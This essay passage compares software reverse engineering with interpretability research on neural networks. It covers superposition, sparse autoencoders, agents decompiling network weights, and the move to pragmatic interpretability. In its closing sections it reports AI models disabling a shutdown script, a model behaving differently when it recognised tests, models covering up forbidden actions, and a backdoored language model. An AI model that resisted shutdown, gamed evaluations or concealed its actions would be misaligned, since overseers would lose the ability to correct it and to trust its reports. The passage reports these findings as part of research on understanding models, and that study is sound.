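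*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the toy model's method may be absent even where it would fit best. A model could answer questions about days, months and hours by adding directly on a circle of 7, 12 or 24 positions, but Llama-3.1-8B reportedly does an ordinary base-10 sum first and then converts the result. To find the month six months after August, it would compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 to February.

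A matching fingerprint is only partial evidence, because different algorithms can leave the same one. Some small transformers do modular addition with a method called the Pizza algorithm, which also places numbers on circles. It starts from half the total angle (210° in the example above) and converts that into the answer. The wave formula has a similar weakness, because a neuron that just adds up its inputs will match it whenever the numbers lie on a circle, whatever the network does next.

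The toy model may also learn a different method from the real one. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, from random weights, it reached 94% accuracy without any of the short waves, and its answers were often off by one. Following Nanda's second step with this model would have produced the wrong fingerprints. Zhou and colleagues traced the difference to how the pre-trained model represents numbers at its input. Giving those representations to an untrained GPT-2 small and keeping them fixed raised its accuracy after training from 54% to 100%.

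Researchers also disagree about whether language models have a single algorithm for addition. *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (Belinkov, 2025) describes arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", in which a few neurons each capture some small pattern. The two accounts may partly overlap, since a neuron that favours answers ending in 8 could count as a heuristic or as part of a wave.

### Tools and agents

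In a comment on the post, Florian Magin, who had spent three years on automated reverse engineering at a research institute, argued that Yona's account left out the tools. He wrote that people can reverse engineer modern software by hand only because decades of work have automated so much of the process. When an analyst opens a file, programs such as IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja first run an automatic analysis, which can take hours for a large binary. They map which instructions can follow which and how data moves between them, and then decompile the code. Even the website used in Mantovani and colleagues' study, which had no decompiler, drew the program's branches and filled in the names of library functions.

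Magin expected interpretability to need a similar layer. Once a tool has turned a program into a graph, it can replace a familiar group of nodes with a single label. For instance, it might label a complicated run of instructions as an optimised routine for copying text. He suggested that induction heads might be a first label of this kind for networks. In his view, toy models are interesting only because larger models may contain the same structures, which tools could then recover automatically. He also expected networks to be harder, because compilers usually save space by storing a function once and calling it from many places, and training probably doesn't.

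Yona agreed that a graph was probably the most critical step towards a higher-level understanding. He questioned why it would have taken decades, since computer scientists had described machines with graphs from the start. Magin replied that he meant the accumulated engineering, and that the makers of IDA could charge whatever they liked until good competitors appeared. Yona proposed looking for graph-like concepts that describe a network's computation, and then building a tool like IDA on top of them.

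Parts of that tool now exist. Researchers have extended circuit tracing to larger models with attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a given prompt. Other methods rank a model's parts by importance. GPT-J has more than 400,000 neurons, too many to patch one at a time, so Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated each neuron's effect from gradients, which measure how much a small change would alter the output. They kept the top 1% and set the rest to their averages, and the model still completed 80% of the prompts. This method finds the important neurons quickly, but the researchers still had to work out what those neurons computed. In November 2025, Belinkov said that interpretability had so far dealt with simple tasks and small models, and called for more automation and AI agents.

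A year later, agents could do some of this work. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can look at the raw weights of a small network and name the game it plays. It can also write such networks from scratch. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) then asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to decompile a network that Astra had written to play Breakout. The agents could analyse the weights with code but not run the network. Each produced a Python program within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

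This is full decompilation, but the network was an easy case. Astra seems to have planned a set of rules and translated them into weights, 96% of which were zero. Training leaves hardly any weights at zero and follows no written plan. When Goworek and colleagues trained a network to play Whac-A-Mole, Astra found all nine holes from the weights and named the game in each of three runs. But it wrongly described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it, and misread the whacking action. In all 10 attempts, Astra also picked out a language model that the researchers had poisoned throughout training, but it never found the phrase that triggers the bad behaviour.

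Agents do better when what they are looking for has a known fingerprint. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small language models and a Python session. In all 15 runs, its answer included the head that copies earlier text. Nanda, whom Goworek and colleagues cite, called Astra's results "old school mechanistic interpretability research". An agent that can do this reliably could take over much of Nanda's fifth step.

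An agent can fix a fault in a model without establishing its cause. Astra traced a small Qwen model's tendency to reason in loops to one direction in its activations and removed that direction, which raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In Kundu's replication, Claude adjusted the output stage instead, and the score rose from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%. Part of that gain came from making the model's word choice more random. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for such work, concludes that models still lack the precision to repair specific faults without causing other damage.

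Agents also make the ungrounded guesses that Chan warned about. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of a network that classifies satellite images with 99.6% accuracy, without saying what the images were. Claude worked out that a feature for dark green raised the score of output 4. But it then wrongly concluded that the network had been trained on a well-known set of animal and vehicle photographs, and labelled output 4 "frog" when it stood for trees.

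## Where the comparison breaks down

Interpretability researchers often have none of the three things Yona's methods rely on: data in familiar formats, a programmer whose choices he can guess, and a question he can answer without understanding the whole program.

### Finding the variables

Nanda's notes call it a "big disanalogy" that software's input formats are usually standard, while a network's have to be discovered.

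Reverse engineers sometimes start with less information. Yona's hardest example is a binary copied from a router, where he may not know the operating system, the programming language or even the type of processor. He reasons from what any such program must do, such as run loops and move data around in memory. Its instructions for handling whole numbers might also be one byte long where others are two. Each pattern he finds helps him identify more of the program. This is closer to the situation of someone studying a neural network, although engineers designed the router's formats, and he may eventually recognise them.

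Olah argues that to understand a program's operations, a reverse engineer must first work out which stretches of memory form one variable, and then what each variable stands for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, so a researcher can interpret it only by knowing what both activations represent. Olah concludes that splitting activations into separately understandable parts is arguably the central task of the field, and he puts it ahead of finding modules. A program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but he calls the thought of one without coherent variables "terrifying".

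A program's memory is usually easy to split into meaningful parts because most bytes hold a single thing, partly because programmers find this convenient and partly because processors handle whole bytes efficiently. In a neural network, the step that replaces negative totals with zero acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. This pressure is weaker than the one from processors, and many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

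### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation is superposition. In a small example, a network stores three features in two dimensions. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a combination of features by adding their vectors. To read a feature back, it multiplies the sum by that feature's vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the two products.

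| Active features | Stored point | Readings for A, B and C | After replacing negatives with zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out, so the network can't distinguish this case from one with no active features. The arrangement therefore works well when features rarely occur together. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one.

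A person reading the network has a harder time, because neither stored number is a variable in Olah's sense. The first number, for example, is −0.5 both when only B is active and when only C is active.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard reply in three steps: decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test whether the descriptions are correct. For the first step, researchers have relied heavily on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to express the first one's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it also learns.

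The preference for using few directions makes this possible. In the example, the point (0.5, 0.87) could be A + B or 2A + 2B + C, since adding equal amounts of all three arrows changes nothing. If amounts can't be negative, A + B uses the fewest features, and it is the right answer.

In real models, the answers are only approximate. Sharkey and colleagues report that when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wrote that this kind of error showed no sign of going away. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had expected classifiers built on their features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this proved mostly false.

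Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than much simpler techniques when the researcher already knows which concept to look for.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the early evidence for superposition. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which introduced the idea with a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. He now says that nothing later in the network reads that combination back out, so the network wasn't representing a car there. He blames InceptionV1's confusing last layer on flaws in the architecture. After he added later design improvements, without changing the model's size or training data, he found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

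Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately. He estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls the audits preliminary and says the figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites a related result from Cammarata's company, Goodfire, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its error by only 2.9%. The same post notes that nobody outside the leading labs can check whether this holds for their unpublished designs.

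If Cammarata is right, a network's memory is more like ordinary bytes without labels than like scrambled data, which would help a great deal. But Olah also argues that a variable's meaning comes partly from how the rest of the program uses it, and a list of what activates each neuron doesn't show how the rest of the network uses that neuron.

### A program without a programmer

When Yona studies a program, he asks what would be a reasonable way to implement the behaviour and, if there are several, which one the programmer might have chosen. Nobody chose how a trained network implements its behaviour. A network that people did design shows how useful these questions can be.

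The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle consisting of a neural network and all its weights. The network returned 0 for almost any input, including the text "vegetable dog". According to Jane Street, one solver, a university student named Alex, saw at once that all the weights were whole numbers, so someone had designed the network by hand.

He started with the last two layers, as the puzzle suggested. They compare 16 numbers computed by the network with 16 fixed ones. If d is the difference between a computed number and its fixed counterpart, the layers calculate

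max(0, d − 1) − 2 × max(0, d) + max(0, d + 1).

When the numbers are equal, d is 0 and the result is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. When d is 3, the result is 2 − 6 + 4 = 0, and when d is −3, all three terms are zero. The result is 1 only when the numbers match. The final neuron adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so it is active only if every number matches.

Alex now had to find an input that produced those 16 numbers. After hours of looking for readable circuits, he tried to automate the search. He turned the network into a system of equations and inequalities, with an extra whole-number variable for each neuron to record whether its total was negative. He then gave the system to a solver, which ran without finishing.

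He then simplified the network. Many neurons merely copied a value from the previous layer, so he merged them with their sources. He also merged neurons with identical inputs. This cut the problem from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Next he calculated the largest value each neuron could take, found that many could only be 0 or 1, and switched to a solver for true-or-false problems. In a day it reduced 200,000 variables to 20,000, then made no further progress.

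Alex made progress by considering what the network's designer had intended. The designer had built the network to be solvable and interesting, and a solver could probably have cracked random weights. Alex therefore reasoned that the designer must have included a function that is hard to run backwards, such as a hash function. He also noticed that the layer widths followed a pattern that repeated exactly 32 times, and he learned from ChatGPT that common hash functions work in 32 blocks. He ran text through the network, compared the second-to-last layer with several well-known hashes of the same text, and found that it matched the MD5 hash.

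Alex also lost time guessing at the author's intentions. The network gave wrong hashes for inputs longer than 32 characters, and he suspected this was a deliberate clue. He spent two days matching neurons to the variables of MD5 and traced the fault to how the first seven layers stored the length of the input. It was an ordinary bug that Jane Street hadn't known about. The answer was two English words, which he found by trying pairs from a word list. An earlier attempt with the 10,000 most common words had failed because the list was too short.

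Some of Alex's clues would have been available even if the network had no human author. The 32 repeated blocks were a motif, and comparing hashes with a layer's activations is the sort of test that works on any network. But he could only test methods that people had already invented, and a trained network may use one that nobody has considered. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of modular addition, which researchers hadn't expected the network to solve with waves.

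Knowing the pressures of training can partly make up for the lack of an author. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda compared training to evolution. Neither selects for results that people can understand, but both work within limits, and biologists have learned a lot about organisms that nobody designed. A researcher can therefore ask which computations would reduce the training error, and which ones the architecture makes easy or unavoidable. Yona's explanation of the repeated-word failure, for example, followed from the way attention averages over earlier words. Such reasoning seems better for explaining a mechanism than for predicting one, as modular addition shows.

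Researchers can also watch a network develop. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and thinks it accounts for most of the remaining neurons that look polysemantic. If the pattern is as common as he thinks, a network's training history could explain why neurons detect odd combinations of things, much as a project's old versions explain odd code.

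However, motifs may cover only part of a network. Google DeepMind's team suspects that networks combine some legible structure with a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. The team attributes the field's successes to the legible structure and says researchers have made little progress on the heuristics.

### Partial answers and complete accounts

Yona calls full reverse engineering a massive waste of time. He wants a few bits of information that narrow down his guesses. This surprised Nanda, who had assumed the goal was to turn the whole program back into source code. Many people in interpretability saw their own work in a similar way. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the aim of his company and the field as a very precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

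The difference comes partly from the two groups' goals. A hacker who needs one way past a password check can ignore nearly all of the program, and knows when the attack has worked. Some safety researchers hoped to show that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving people. Finding one such mechanism would disprove this, but researchers can't prove it by finding harmless circuits while other parts of the model remain unexplained. Wiblin raised the concern with Nanda that even if researchers understood 90% or 99% of a model, the deception could be in the rest.

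Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model contains a harmful mechanism, and researchers understand nine-tenths of the model perfectly and find nothing harmful. If the mechanism was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, the chance that it exists falls to 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. But harmful mechanisms may be unusually hard to recognise. If half of them would be in the unexplained tenth, the chance falls only to 0.05/0.95, or about 5%. Partial understanding is useful evidence in both cases, but its strength depends on an assumption about the part that nobody understands.

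In late 2022 David Krueger, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reverse Engineering*, asked whether reverse engineering was the right place to start. Deep learning produces advanced systems that people don't understand, and reverse engineering tries to explain them. Engineering would instead start with AI systems that people understand and make them more advanced. Krueger thought competition between developers favoured reverse engineering and safety favoured engineering, and he saw no need to choose only one.

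One commenter replied that the two mix in practice, since debugging is a targeted form of reverse engineering. Another argued that people would need interpretability skills anyway, because even a large, well-documented system can contain bugs and interactions its engineers never intended. Jane Street's network is a small example, since its designers built it by hand and still learned of the bug from a solver.

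Krueger agreed that any system would need testing, but he doubted that reverse engineering solves the main problem, which is that a complete explanation of a very complex system may be too much for people to understand. He saw no reason why taking a system apart should make the explanation easier to understand than building the system carefully would. This seems a strong objection to seeking complete explanations, but it hardly applies to someone who only wants to find the cause of one fault.

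By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had moved towards that narrower kind of work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had dropped complete reverse engineering as its main goal. Its reasons included superposition, the errors of sparse autoencoders, and self-repair, the effect that GPT-2 small's backup heads produce. It also noted that models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so a single pass through the network covers only a small part of what they do.

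The team now picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It aims to drop an exploratory idea after about two weeks without signs of progress, much as Yona leaves a branch of the mind map when its time is up.

In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look inside it. The explanation may not cover every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification.

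In another case, Anthropic's researchers did use a model's internals, but they got a useful result with very little understanding of the mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. The researchers took the difference in activations between a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted that direction while the model ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind's team notes that such a direction could itself carry ideas about misbehaviour and so cause some of it, though the team doubts that this happened here.

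Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but now favours work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. Another reason is that models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what drove them. Anthropic also says it has developed ways to describe a model's inner workings in plain language.

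These changes bring interpretability closer to the way Yona works, but some researchers still want the complete account. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* replied to the pragmatic turn within days. Gao argues that understanding mechanisms makes it much easier to tell what is going on, and that researchers are finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the network. He cites his group's work on sparse circuits, which come from training networks with most weights set to zero.

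A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected to choosing research by its expected benefits, because Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be useful. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity and that more ambitious goals might be achieved with time, but argues that an additional researcher would probably do more good working on a practical problem.

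How close researchers are to a complete account of a network depends on what counts as complete. Cammarata says he mostly understands his improved version of InceptionV1, meaning he can say what its neurons respond to and follow the circuits between them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a stricter standard. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and failed. They think networks with a few hundred parameters probably need to become easy to understand before anyone can fully explain a model with billions.
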